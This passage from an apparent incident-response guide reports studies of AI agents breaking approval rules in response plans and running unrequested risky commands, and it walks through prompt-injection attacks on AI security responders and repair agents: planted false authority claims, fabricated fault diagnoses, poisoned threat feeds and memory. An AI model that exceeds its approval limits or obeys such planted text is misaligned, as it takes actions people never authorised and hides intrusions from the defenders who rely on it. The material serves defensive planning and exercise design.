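An intrusion often sets off several alerts, so suppressing one may not hide it. Suppose an attack produces five alerts and a false claim of authority has a 68% chance of suppressing each one. If the results were independent, the chance of suppressing all five would be 0.68⁵, or about 15%. At the 33% rate for fixed answers, it would be 0.33⁵, or about 0.4%, which is nearly forty times lower.

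But the attacker will probably put the same marker in all five entries. A model that accepts the marker once is likely to accept it again, so the results aren't independent. If the model always treated all five entries alike, they would all disappear 68% of the time without defences and 33% of the time with fixed answers. The true rates probably lie between these figures and the ones that assume independence.

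Repetition can also work against the attacker. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes tests of five small open models that summarised logs. In batches of ten entries, one planted entry succeeded in 60.4% of runs, while several copies succeeded in 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise. The models received all the copies at once, whereas an AI responder may read each alert separately.

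A good inject therefore leaves one of the five alerts open. The analyst who receives it should look for related alerts, including closed ones. Many teams' screens hide closed alerts by default, so the facilitator can ask the analyst to show how they would find the other four.

### False diagnoses without an order

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studies agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. The attack plants text that gives a believable explanation of a fault and a matching repair, without telling the agent to abandon its task.

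1. The attacker explores a public website to find its pages and forms and the software it runs on.
2. The attacker sends requests that will fail, such as requests for missing pages, with the false explanation in every field that the server might log.
3. The errors set off an alert, which starts the agent.
4. The agent searches the logs for the cause and finds the planted explanation.
5. It recommends or carries out the matching repair, which might install software from the attacker's source or bring back a version with a known flaw.

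The attack gives the agent an easy answer to the problem it is already trying to solve. Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials across three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, and the attack succeeded in 90% of them. It succeeded less often against GPT-4.1 (84%) than against the older GPT-4o (96%). A hotel-booking application was the hardest target, at 82%, because it recorded the attacker's text only as part of a web address, which garbled the text.

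Ten ordinary prompt injections all failed in the setting that had been easiest for the attacker, and the agent identified about half of them as malicious. A company that tested its agent only with phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions" would therefore have wrongly concluded that the agent was safe. Specialised detectors missed most of the false diagnoses. Those from Microsoft and Meta caught none, and a third detector caught 15%.

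In one demonstration, the agent looked up the server's exact software version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the false diagnosis. A human reviewer could easily take this detail as a sign of careful work, so it is worth including in an exercise.

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During setup, it sends a harmless marker through every form and page it can find and records where the marker appears in the logs. It then replaces any text in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12". AIOpsShield blocked every attack in their tests. On 36 runs with ordinary faults and no attacker, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

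The defence can miss a form that nobody found during setup or a log entry with no regular format, and it doesn't cover other sources, such as a hostile tool. A more serious problem for security teams is that the text it removes may be the evidence. An analyst investigating a break-in often needs to know what a visitor typed, though an agent repairing a faulty server seldom does. A company could let the AI responder read the cleaned version and keep the original for people, as AIOpsShield does, but someone would then have to read the original.

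### Newer models and the wording of the question

In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima demonstrated attacks on an agent that investigates compromised computers. The agent used Velociraptor, a program that collects evidence from machines and can run commands on them. Nakajima planted text in the details of a scheduled task on a Windows machine. Different versions of the text made the agent report that it had found no threat, flag a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as malicious, or run the attacker's program with Velociraptor's high privileges. In one demonstration, the agent then attacked a connected Linux machine.

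Nakajima then measured how often the text hid the threat, running 50 trials for each combination of four models and four ways of asking for the investigation.

| How the analyst asked | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
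| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

Qwen3-235B was either completely safe or almost certain to fail, depending on how the analyst worded the request. Nakajima credits the fixed form for the safe result, but the request that used it also set out the steps of the investigation and named the signs to look for, which may also have helped. It also required reasons and specific evidence. This might explain why it worked better than Pandey and Bhujang's fixed answers, which asked for little more than a label.

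*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models on cloud logs that contained harmful repair commands, many of them attributed to a fictitious company procedure. Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The tests intercepted the commands before they could do damage. Telling the models to investigate without making repairs cut the rate to zero or close to it for most of them, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials.

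Claude Sonnet 4.6 still ran some other risky command of its own in 19.4% of trials, which it never did with harmless logs. Safety filters from Microsoft and Google and an open-source detector each caught at most one of the 32 planted texts, although they detected the same texts outside a log. The timestamps and error codes around the text apparently made it look routine.

All of these models are older than the strongest ones now in use. Claude Fable 5 did much better than its predecessors in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool descriptions, and newer models may also resist planted logs better. But many companies keep older or smaller models for log analysis because they are cheap or can run without sending sensitive data outside the company. The designer should find out which model the company's AI responder uses.

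### Poisoned knowledge bases and memory

An AI responder also reads material that helps it interpret the logs, such as lists of company machines, old tickets and threat-intelligence feeds. These feeds contain addresses and files that other organisations have linked to attacks, and some accept contributions from the public. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis et al., 2026) describes an attacker who submits an address with instructions hidden in its description. The system fetches the description and gives it to the AI responder only when an alert mentions that address, perhaps months later.

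The attack fails if the system never retrieves the planted text. Emerging Evaluations Project ran 2,250 tests in which a search step chose the log entries for the model to read. The attacker succeeded in 16.1% of them, but never when the search missed the planted entry. The attack can also fail after retrieval. In one set of tests with 100 entries, a disguised entry reached the model every time but never worked.

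The high success rate in batches of ten is a problem for investigators because a good analyst narrows a search to a few relevant entries. An attacker can make a planted entry look relevant by mentioning the kinds of suspicious activity the analyst is searching for.

Memory creates a longer-lasting problem. Suppose an AI responder reads a log entry that falsely claims a machine is an approved scanner, closes the alert and saves a note for next time. Deleting the log entry doesn't delete the note, and a search for the attacker's text won't find it because the note is in the AI responder's own words. Closed tickets can have the same effect if the AI responder consults them as precedents. Gazani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence, which checks each alert separately, doesn't solve the problem of poisoned memory.

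The facilitator's truth should list every source the AI responder consults and who can write to each one. It should also record whether the responder logs what it retrieved for each conclusion, because the players will need that log later.

### Filters, permissions and approval rules

Gazani and colleagues tested two layers of defence on 20 planted instructions. A filter that looks for known phrases and unusual formats caught three. A second layer, which asks a language model whether the alert contains an attack, caught 18. One of the two it missed tried to misuse a response tool, and the other overrode the model's instructions. They report results only for attacks, so it isn't clear how many harmless alerts the second layer would block.

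Limiting the agent's permissions is a more dependable defense against harmful actions. Nakajima found that Velociraptor's ordinary investigator role prevented the agent from running the attacker's commands. The role did not prevent hidden threats or false accusations, since the agent needs no special permission to write a wrong report.

Nguyen's defence restricts the targets of automatic actions. The system may block an address only if it comes from a trusted field in the log, never from the model's own reasoning. With all the defences on, none of the eight scenarios led to a harmful action, but eight is a small sample. A defence that failed 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all eight (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). The company also has to choose its trusted fields carefully, because some systems copy the visitor's address from a line that the visitor can write.

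Approval rules need to be enforced outside the model even when there is no attacker. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two models to propose response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector security centre. Some actions, such as restoring a machine, needed approval. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the approval rules in 36% of plans, and this rate rose to 87% when the researchers added the rules to its instructions. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 54% to 47% with the same change. A simple program that checked each plan against the rules removed all 466 unapproved actions.

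If players say that the AI responder has instructions to ask before isolating a server, the facilitator should ask what would stop it from isolating one without asking.

### What an AI responder misses without an attacker's help

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline because its evidence contained no text planted to mislead the models. It tested 23 models on disk copies from 10 compromised machines, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. The models had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. No model found and planned repairs for every problem on any machine.

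Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall scores, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, though these cover only nine machines because it refused to analyse the tenth. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection but only 36.0% for planning. The models were good at following alerts, but 60–70% of the attackers' actions on each machine had not triggered any. They often missed the hidden changes that let an attacker return after a restart. Their repair plans tended to remove the malicious file without replacing stolen passwords or checking that the repair had worked.

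Giving the models an experienced team's general procedures often helped. GPT-5.4's planning score on one machine rose from 26% to 83%. But GLM-5.1's detection score on another machine fell by 12 points, probably because the model stopped after the last listed procedure.

A bad summary is weak evidence of poisoning. Before an exercise, the designer should run the AI responder several times on the same logs, with and without the planted entry. If it misses the attack in both cases, the scenario demonstrates an ordinary limitation of the tool, which may be more useful to practise.

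### Comparing the summary with the logs

The bug-fix case needs only a small change to test this. When the hijacked coding agent copies customer records, the user-agent field in its requests now contains a false note saying that the copying is part of an approved migration. The AI responder treats the note as true. One group of players receives the responder's summary, and the other receives the raw logs.

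| Time | What happened | Summary group receives | Log group receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | The agent copies customer records with the false note attached | "Planned migration, low risk" | Access records that include the note |
| 10:41 | The AI responder closes the alert and saves the migration as approved | One closed alert | The alert without a verdict |
| 13:20 | The agent copies payment records in a second session, without the note | "Continuation of approved migration" | Access records with no explanation |
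| 16:30 | A customer complains that a stranger knows their account details | The complaint | The complaint |

Play begins with the complaint. The facilitator tells the groups that they have different material but doesn't mention poisoning, because players who expect a trick will distrust everything. Each group has twenty minutes to write down what it thinks happened, what it would do now, how sure it is and which record supports its answer. The facilitator reveals the planted entry only after the groups have read their answers aloud.

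The log group needs a realistic quantity of logs. If it receives twelve lines and one is strange, it will find the answer in a minute and everyone will conclude that the AI responder is useless. A few hundred lines, searched with the company's usual tool, make a fairer comparison. The logs should be on paper or on a machine without an AI assistant, so that nobody pastes the planted entry into an assistant.

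The summary group will probably finish first, which counts in the AI responder's favour. A fast answer that is right nine times in ten may be useful if people can catch the errors. With only three or four people in each group, one good analyst can account for the whole difference between the groups. The facilitator should divide experienced staff evenly and treat the result as material for discussion, since one session can't measure the tool's accuracy.

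The log group may be fooled too, because people tend to believe a note about an approved migration, and Pasquini and colleagues designed their false diagnoses to convince human reviewers. Either group would do best to phone the team that supposedly approved the migration. If nobody calls, the company has found a gap that would remain even if it switched off the AI responder.

If the real AI responder rejects the false note in every test, the designer can try planting it in an old ticket or a threat feed. If that also fails, the facilitator's truth should record that the bad summary is invented.

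### When to stop relying on the AI responder

After the reveal, somebody will propose switching the AI responder off. The facilitator should make clear how many alerts would then go unread. If the company receives 400 alerts a day and an analyst needs six minutes for each, checking them all takes 40 hours. Three analysts working eight-hour shifts have 24 hours between them, so they would leave 160 alerts unread each day, and one of those might report the attacker's next step.

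The company could also let the AI responder keep sorting alerts but stop it from closing them or taking action. This is often the best choice, although a poisoned AI responder could still put the important alert at the bottom of the queue. Analysts can reduce that risk by checking a random sample from the bottom. The players should name the person who can make this change and say whether it also stops actions already waiting to run.

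The facilitator learns more by finding out when the players would have made this decision unprompted. They had a warning before the reveal, because the two groups' accounts of the same events disagreed. A response plan can turn such warnings into rules. For example, it could revoke the AI responder's permission to close alerts whenever an analyst finds a benign verdict that rests only on text an outsider could have written. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields behind any benign verdict, which would make this rule practical.

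The players also need a condition for switching the AI responder back on. If they restart it, the facilitator can report that the saved note about the migration is still there and has just led the responder to close another alert.

### Which conclusions to reopen

The review should start from the moment the AI responder could first have read the planted material. Players who start from the 16:30 complaint would miss the alert closed at 10:41 and the 13:20 summary that relied on it.

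In this scenario, the players need to reopen only a few conclusions. The facilitator can make it harder by revealing that a similar note entered the company's knowledge base nine days earlier. Since then, the AI responder has closed 1,240 alerts. At five minutes each, rechecking them all would take about 103 hours. If the system recorded which documents it retrieved, the players can find the 85 closures that used the poisoned note and recheck them in about seven hours. Without that record, they have to choose which alerts to check first. They can sensibly start with closed alerts about the affected keys and machines, then check any automatic action still in force, such as a blocked address or an exception to a security rule.

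Searching for the exact words of the planted note is quick and worth doing, but it will miss text split across several entries and anything the AI responder paraphrased. Players who report only two matches should have to explain why they think the note's content appears nowhere else.

People will also have relied on the bad conclusions. The final inject can be an email that a manager sent at noon, after seeing that the alert was closed, assuring a large customer that nobody had touched its records. The players have to decide who will correct it and how much they can honestly say before the review is finished.

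## Preserving evidence, containing the agent and reporting the incident

An exercise needs a standard for judging the players, and the obvious one is the company's response plan. If the plan doesn't cover an agent's memory, for example, nobody can say whether the players were right to erase it. Brennen's nine policy topics are a good outline for filling gaps in the plan because they concern decisions and responsibilities, which change less often than attack techniques. The right-hand column shows one way to fill in the topics for all three attacks.

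| Topic | What the plan could say |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | The agent's owner, someone who can revoke its keys, a security analyst and a lawyer |
| Who decides | The incident lead may stop any agent, and the alternate may do so if the lead doesn't answer within ten minutes |
| Triage | The team rates an incident by the agent's reach as well as by what the logs confirm |
| Reproducing and verifying | Engineers test in an isolated copy, and a failed attempt doesn't close the case |
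| Watching or cutting off | The lead may allow 15 minutes of watching if no customer data can leave |
| Chain of custody | One analyst copies the records, notes the time and stores a fingerprint of each file |
| Communications | Responders use a channel that no agent can read |
| Accountability | The head of engineering answers for the response as a whole |
| Revision | The security lead updates the plan within 30 days of an exercise |

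The triage rule follows *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), which recommends rating severity by what a system could have accessed as well as by what it did. The paper also lists at least four owners of an AI incident: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. Unless the plan puts one of them in charge, each can reasonably wait for another to act.

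The communications rule is easy to overlook. Many agents can read the company's chat system, so responders who plan containment there may reveal their plan to the attacker.

### What to capture before it disappears

Ezell and colleagues meant their list of agent records mainly for incidents without an attacker. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They add reads and writes to the agent's memory, messages between agents, and the chain of delegation, which records who or what passed the task to the agent. The table adapts their scheme to the three attacks.

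| Evidence | Question it answers | How responders can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The full context | What did the model have before it when it acted? | The harness shortens old text or discards it when the session ends |
| Tool descriptions as the server sent them | Did a description contain an instruction? | The server sends a clean description next time |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent request and receive? | The storage period runs out |
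| Approvals | Did a person, a saved setting or nobody allow the action? | The tool keeps only the current setting |
| Model, harness and configuration versions | Which system acted? | An automatic update replaces them |
| Memory before and after | Will the attack affect later sessions? | The agent overwrites its notes |
| Identity and delegation | On whose behalf did the agent act? | Several agents share one key |
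| Running processes and connections | What continues outside the session? | Someone restarts the machine |

Tool descriptions are especially easy to lose because a responder who queries the server later may get a clean version, as in the holiday-server scenario, so the harness or a gateway has to save each description when it arrives.

Pustozerova and colleagues point out that hostile text may exist in the context only while the agent is running. Some harnesses save a transcript to disk, but it may leave out standing instructions, tool descriptions or text that the harness has shortened. Before the exercise, the designer should close a harmless session and check what remains.

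Saving the whole context at every round quickly takes up a lot of storage. If the context grows evenly to 200,000 tokens over 50 rounds, the 50 copies contain about 5.1 million tokens. Storing each addition once takes only 200,000 tokens and is enough if the log also records when the harness removed or shortened anything.

Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the autonomy an agent's design allows from the autonomy it had during the incident. A company's policy might require approval for every command even though the developer chose "always allow" months earlier. Responders should record both the policy and the setting, because someone who saw only the policy would think a person had approved the attack.

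A coding agent with a developer's permissions can often edit its own transcript. Copies should therefore go to a store the agent can't change, and players should compare them with records from the cloud provider or the database. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends keeping logs of calls to MCP servers and of what those servers then ran.

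These records contain personal data and sometimes passwords. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend strict access controls, time limits and masking where possible, since investigators can't use a log the company had no right to keep. Responders can usually identify a key from its fingerprint or last few characters without storing the key itself. The EU's AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but an attacker who plants material gradually may go unnoticed for longer.

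Players may want to use an AI model to read the evidence. CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools too, and recommends running them in isolation where the risk justifies it. The model may also refuse to read hostile material, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with one of the ten machines in Wang and colleagues' tests. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest arranging access to an alternative model beforehand. A facilitator can test this by announcing that the usual model has refused.

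### Why a replay may not repeat the act

Microsoft warns that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. The output can vary by chance or because files have changed. The agent's memory may also now include notes from the first attack, and an attacker's website can show the agent a different page from the one it shows an investigator.

Meghnagi and colleagues recommend reconstructing events from the logs rather than relying on a rerun of the agent. A rerun is still useful for testing an explanation. If the agent copies records only when the planted file is present, the file is a likely cause, but engineers still have to confirm from the original logs that the agent read it before acting. They should do the rerun in an isolated copy of the environment with decoy credentials, because a successful rerun repeats the attack.

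### What survives when the session ends

Suppose the developer in the bug-fix case closes the coding agent at 10:45. The model stops choosing actions, but four other things may continue.

The cloud key still works. The cloud provider checks whether a key is valid but has no information about the session, so anyone with a copy can keep using it.

Programs the agent started may still be running after the agent stops. The package from the Sentry attack, for example, runs as a separate process, so it can continue without the agent or schedule itself to start again after a restart.

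Changed configuration remains on disk, so a new hook, tool server or instruction file will take effect when the developer next opens the project, perhaps through a different agent.

Memory may also carry the attack into later work, as with the AI responder's saved note about an approved migration.

Revoking a key can also leave the attacker with access. Many services exchange a long-lived credential for a temporary token, and some accept the token until it expires. If the attacker obtained a one-hour token at 10:50 and the team revokes the original credential at 11:00, the token may work until 11:50. The attacker may also have used the key to create another, so the team has to check what each credential created. When players say they have revoked a key, the facilitator should ask whether that also ends existing sessions.

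The team shouldn't put a replacement key on a machine where hostile code may still be running, because the attacker would get that key too. It can revoke the old key immediately from a clean machine and install the replacement later.

### A defensible order of containment

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, whereas CSC Isle of Man, a government cybersecurity body, says to stop ongoing harm first and keep containment reversible. A team can usually choose a first action that stops the harm without erasing evidence, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. Switching the laptop off would erase its working memory.

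1. **Stop the harm.** Cut the agent's outgoing connections and pause it, leaving the machine on. If someone is using a stolen key from elsewhere, revoke that key now.
2. **Copy what will vanish.** Save the context, running processes, connections and tool descriptions, with a limit of perhaps ten minutes. Ask outside providers to keep their logs.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Cover everything within the agent's reach, starting with keys that can create other keys, publish software or change live systems. Try each old key to confirm that it fails.
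4. **End what the agent started.** Stop its processes, then remove scheduled tasks, hooks and unapproved tool servers.
5. **Quarantine the source.** Copy the false report, package or knowledge-base entry, then put the original where no agent can read it.
6. **Look for others.** Find every agent that read the same material and repeat the steps for each one.

Disconnecting the developer's laptop doesn't stop an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, so the plan has to name the administrative setting that does. The first step in containing an AI responder is to withdraw its permission to close alerts and take action.

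Some published guidance puts key revocation dangerously late. CoSAI's summary lists key rotation under eradication and recovery, although its quick-start table includes revoking leaked keys in containment. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, is similarly inconsistent. It puts secret rotation under containment when a company cuts off a compromised model supplier, but not until eradication after a prompt injection. Players following the prompt-injection steps could spend an hour adjusting prompt filters while the stolen key still works.

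Revoking everything at once may also stop customer services that share the keys. AISI Japan, the country's AI safety institute, warns that responders who don't grasp the scope of an incident can end up suspending the whole system unnecessarily. Wise's *AI Incident Response*, a guide from the security company Zenity, calls containment "a scoping decision, not an off switch". Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to be able to revoke an agent's access to one connected service within minutes, without redeploying the whole application. A plan could therefore include several levels of containment, from one connection to one agent to every agent in the company, and specify who can order each.

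The team may have to keep its chosen containment level in place for some time. According to Brennen, finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment that says what to do with the system in the meantime. For a support agent, the plan might allow it to draft replies but not send them, name the staff who will take over, and say how long they can keep up. Teams often plan well for the first afternoon but have no plan for the following Monday, so the facilitator can move the clock forward a week and ask who is still doing the agent's work by hand.

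### Watching before cutting access

Brennen's fifth topic, "surveillance vs. interdiction", is whether to watch a misbehaving system or cut it off. Watching can be worthwhile when a person is actively using a stolen key, because they may hold a second key, and revoking the first warns them that the company has noticed. A few minutes of observation could reveal the other key or the address they are using.

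Responders learn much less from leaving the agent running if it is following planted text. The attacker may have written the text weeks ago and may not be watching, and analysts can read the instruction themselves. To see what the agent would do next, they can run it in an isolated copy of its environment.

Watching also lets the damage grow. If an attacker is copying 500 customer records a minute, 15 minutes of observation lets them take another 7,500, and the company will have to explain to those customers why it allowed this. The lead should approve watching only if the team has already stopped the attacker from sending data out or the attacker can reach only decoy data. The team should also set a time limit before it starts watching and have somebody ready to revoke access.

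A player who wants to keep watching should be able to say what they expect to learn and how it would change the response. If they can't, the team should cut access.

### Cleaning a machine or rebuilding it

A team that cleans a compromised machine has to find and reverse every change the attacker made. Rebuilding the machine means wiping it and reinstalling everything from a source that predates the attack, which also removes changes that nobody found. Cleaning preserves the developer's work and settings, but the team can reach a convincing explanation of the attack and still miss a change.

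Once hostile code has run with a developer's permissions, rebuilding the machine is usually the better choice, and it may also be faster. If a rebuild takes four hours and a careful investigation takes sixteen, twelve laptops need 48 hours of work to rebuild or 192 to investigate. The team can rebuild all twelve and investigate disk copies from one or two, which keeps the evidence and gets developers working again. A rebuild may be unnecessary if the agent only read the hostile text and independent logs show that it did nothing afterwards.

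Rebuilding a machine doesn't revoke a stolen key, and malicious settings can return from the project's repository or an online account that synchronises them. Machines in automated build systems are often disposable, so attackers' changes are more likely to persist in stored packages, saved keys and the files that define each job.

Rebuilding an AI responder means restoring its memory and knowledge base from a copy made before the poisoned entry arrived. If the entry arrived nine days ago, the company loses nine days of legitimate notes unless somebody checks them and adds them back.

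### Conditions for switching the agent back on

Pressure to restart the agent often comes before the investigation is complete. The plan should therefore say what the team must show first:

- Someone other than the person who removed the hostile material has searched for remaining copies.
- Old credentials fail when an engineer tries them, and the new ones permit less.
- The agent's software, configuration and tool descriptions match versions that someone has reviewed.
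- Its memory and knowledge base predate the attack, or someone has checked the later entries.
- The original attack fails in repeated tests, and the agent can still do its ordinary work.
- A named person is watching logs that the agent can't alter and can stop it immediately.

The team also has to decide how many tests are enough. If the attack fails in all *n* independent runs, the highest plausible success rate at the usual 95% confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That rate is about 9.5% after 30 failed runs and 1% after about 300. The result applies only to the attack and agent version tested.

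Meghnagi and colleagues warn that each fix can change behaviour in apparently unrelated areas, so tests should include normal tasks as well as attacks. CoSAI recommends a phased return with extra monitoring and leadership approval at the main stages. A coding agent might start with permission to read files and propose changes, then regain the ability to run commands a week later.

Some of OWASP's recovery advice, such as retraining the model, doesn't help much if a company rents its model from a vendor. Its advice on suppliers is more practical. The company should ask the supplier for a written statement that the problem is fixed, then check the new version's digital signature and compare its behaviour with a known baseline. The statement is useful as a record, but it can't replace those checks.

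### What the three guides cover

None of the main guides gives a complete procedure for the three attacks. The third guide in the table is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices published in October. It uses "super intelligence" where the other two use "AI", and it defines an agent as a model with software that gives it tools, which would include an ordinary coding agent.

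| Guide | Main readers | Most useful for these attacks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Security teams, developers and executives | Records to collect, and containment suited to each type of system | No sample playbook for a coding agent or tool server |
| OWASP | Security staff without AI expertise | Steps for malicious packages and compromised suppliers | Asks how to contain an agent without answering |
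| NIST, NSA and CISA | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | Limits on an agent's access, and drills | Treats injected actions as a separate matter |

CoSAI's six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, two forms of memory attack, poisoned search material and the theft of cloud credentials through a server flaw. The prompt-injection playbook comes closest to covering a hijacked coding agent. It scans for known hostile text, then isolates the user's session, filters the retrieved document or disables the agent, depending on whether the text came from a user, a document or the agent's configuration. Its last steps are to alert the security team and log the incident.

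No step in the playbook revokes a credential or checks what the agent has already done. In the Sentry attack, a team following the playbook would filter the false error report while the attacker's program kept running on the laptop. A company can still use the playbook as a starting point, and asking players to find the missing steps would make a good short exercise.

OWASP's guide divides incidents into direct attacks on AI systems, attacks on the supply chain and attacks on outside model providers. A malicious MCP server falls into the supply-chain category. Much of the advice there concerns models, but the instruction to list every version of a malicious package across development and live systems applies directly to a case like postmark-mcp. The guide also recommends quarterly tabletop exercises for companies with 200 to 2,000 employees.

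The US agencies recommend drills and simulations, strict limits on network access, and ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. But their main category, the "control incident", covers only significant "uninstructed" actions that bypass an operator's controls. In a footnote, they count actions caused by an attacker's prompt injection as instructed, so a hijacked coding agent isn't primarily a control incident. It is still a cybersecurity incident under NIST's older definition.

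A response plan should use the same first containment steps whether or not an attacker caused the agent's action, and leave the classification until the evidence is in. The distinction is much less useful to responders in the first hour, when they don't know whether hostile text caused the action. It is still reasonable to study incidents without an attacker separately. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, which Brennen cites, found that 95% were unintentional, though those incidents predate today's coding agents.

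The guidance is also likely to change. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of Special Publication 800-61 and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

### What to put in a report

The company needs more evidence for its investigation than it should disclose. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause an incident just to force the victim to reveal confidential information in its report. For reports that leave the company, they suggest replacing free narrative with standard categories that are broad enough that a rare combination of them doesn't identify the company.

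An internal report should describe the agent's design, list the tools it could use, and record which ones it used, with the inputs and responses for each. It should also identify the account behind each action. In the bug-fix case, an entry might read: "The agent acted at the developer's request, used the developer's cloud key and received no separate approval to read customer records." This wording avoids the misleading statement that the developer copied the records.

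The report should also list confirmed facts separately from what the agent could have accessed, or a lawyer could mistake files the agent might have opened for files the attacker stole.

### Legal deadlines

Most companies that use a coding agent have no AI-specific duty to report incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems and, as Pustozerova and colleagues explain, depends on serious harm, so a compromised agent alone doesn't trigger it. Amendments have postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Data-breach and cybersecurity laws are much more likely to apply.

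| Rule | Whom it binds | Time limit as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that decide how personal data is used | Notice to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
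| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms | First notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission rules | US companies with publicly traded shares | Public filing within four business days of deciding that an incident is material |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Notice to affected people within 60 days of discovery |
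| New York's data-breach law | Organisations holding New Yorkers' private information | Notice to affected residents within 30 days of discovery |

Every US state has its own breach law, and customer contracts may set shorter reporting deadlines. The company's lawyer should confirm the current rules before each exercise because they may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches.

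The reporting deadlines also run from different events. Suppose the security team receives the alert at 10:40 on Tuesday and confirms at 15:00 that customer records have left the company. European regulators generally treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, so the 72 hours would probably end at 15:00 on Friday. If a US-listed company decides the following Monday that the incident is material, its public filing is due that Friday, assuming no holidays.

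An AI responder can make it harder to establish when the reporting period began. If it wrongly closed an alert at 10:41 and a customer complained at 16:30, a regulator may ask why nobody investigated earlier. The company should record both times and let a lawyer decide which one counts as the start.

The GDPR allows a company to supply information in stages, so an unfinished investigation isn't a reason to miss the deadline. If players want to wait for certainty, the facilitator can ask them to write the first notice using only what they know.

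### People outside the company

An attack through an agent can harm customers, suppliers and strangers whose systems the agent reached. The US agencies' guidance addresses these victims, though Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that it leaves them "dangerously exposed". The agencies tell organisations to create a channel for reports from affected third parties, and the eighth practice in the guidance is called "Coordinate with Affected Parties".

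The complaint is still partly right. The practices are written mainly for the organisation that runs the agent, so a company attacked by somebody else's agent needs its own plan. They also place coordination with affected parties in the final stage, after recovery. The introduction says to consult the practices throughout an incident, but a team that followed the stages in order could restart its agent before telling a supplier that the agent had stolen the supplier's key.

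A victim needs to know early which account the agent used, when it had access and which keys to revoke. The company can send this information before it knows the full cause, as long as it marks what is still uncertain.

Reports from outside the company also have to reach someone who can act on them. Before the exercise, the facilitator can send a clearly labelled test message to its published security address and time how long a person takes to answer.

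## A complete three-hour exercise with timings and scoring

The exercise below, an illustration written for this report, combines the three attacks in one incident. The company, its people and the two teams whose scores appear later are fictional, and nobody has run the exercise with real players. An organisation that adapts it should keep the order of events but substitute its own permissions, log-retention periods and response plan.

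Wrenfold is a company of 400 people that sells staff-rota software to care homes. It holds the names, shifts and bank details of 60,000 care workers. Its developers use coding agents connected to an error tracker, a code repository and a cloud account. Its security team uses an AI responder that runs on a vendor's model.

### Players and permissions

| Player | Can do alone | Needs help with |
|---|---|---|
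| Incident lead (head of security) | Open an incident and order any agent stopped | Changing the agents' settings |
| Security analyst | Search logs, disconnect laptops, reopen alerts | Revoking cloud keys |
| Dana, a developer | Merge code that a colleague has reviewed | Anything in live systems |
| Owner of the coding agents | Stop or restart every coding agent with one setting | Stopping live services |
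| Cloud lead | Revoke test keys | Approval to revoke production keys |
| Support lead | Write to customers | Any statement about a data breach |
| Lawyer | Decide when to notify regulators | Establishing the facts |
| Chief operating officer | Delay a release or accept an outage | Technical advice |

Wrenfold's plan has one exception to the approval rule. If customer data is leaving the company, the incident lead may order a production key revoked without waiting for approval. Players receive the plan at the start, but the facilitator doesn't point out the exception.

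A coding agent on a developer's laptop has the developer's permissions and can install packages without asking for approval. Another agent runs in the nightly build job, which has a deployment key that can change live systems and create other keys. The AI responder can read every log and close alerts that it rates as low risk.

Three more people run the session: a facilitator, an engineer who answers questions about the logs, and an evaluator with a clock.

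### The facilitator's truth

| January 2027 | What happened | Where a record survives |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 4, 16:20 | The attacker submits a false error report | Error tracker |
| Tue 5, 10:32 | Dana's coding agent reads the report and installs a package, which copies her repository token and cloud test key | Agent transcript (30 days), laptop network records (7 days) |
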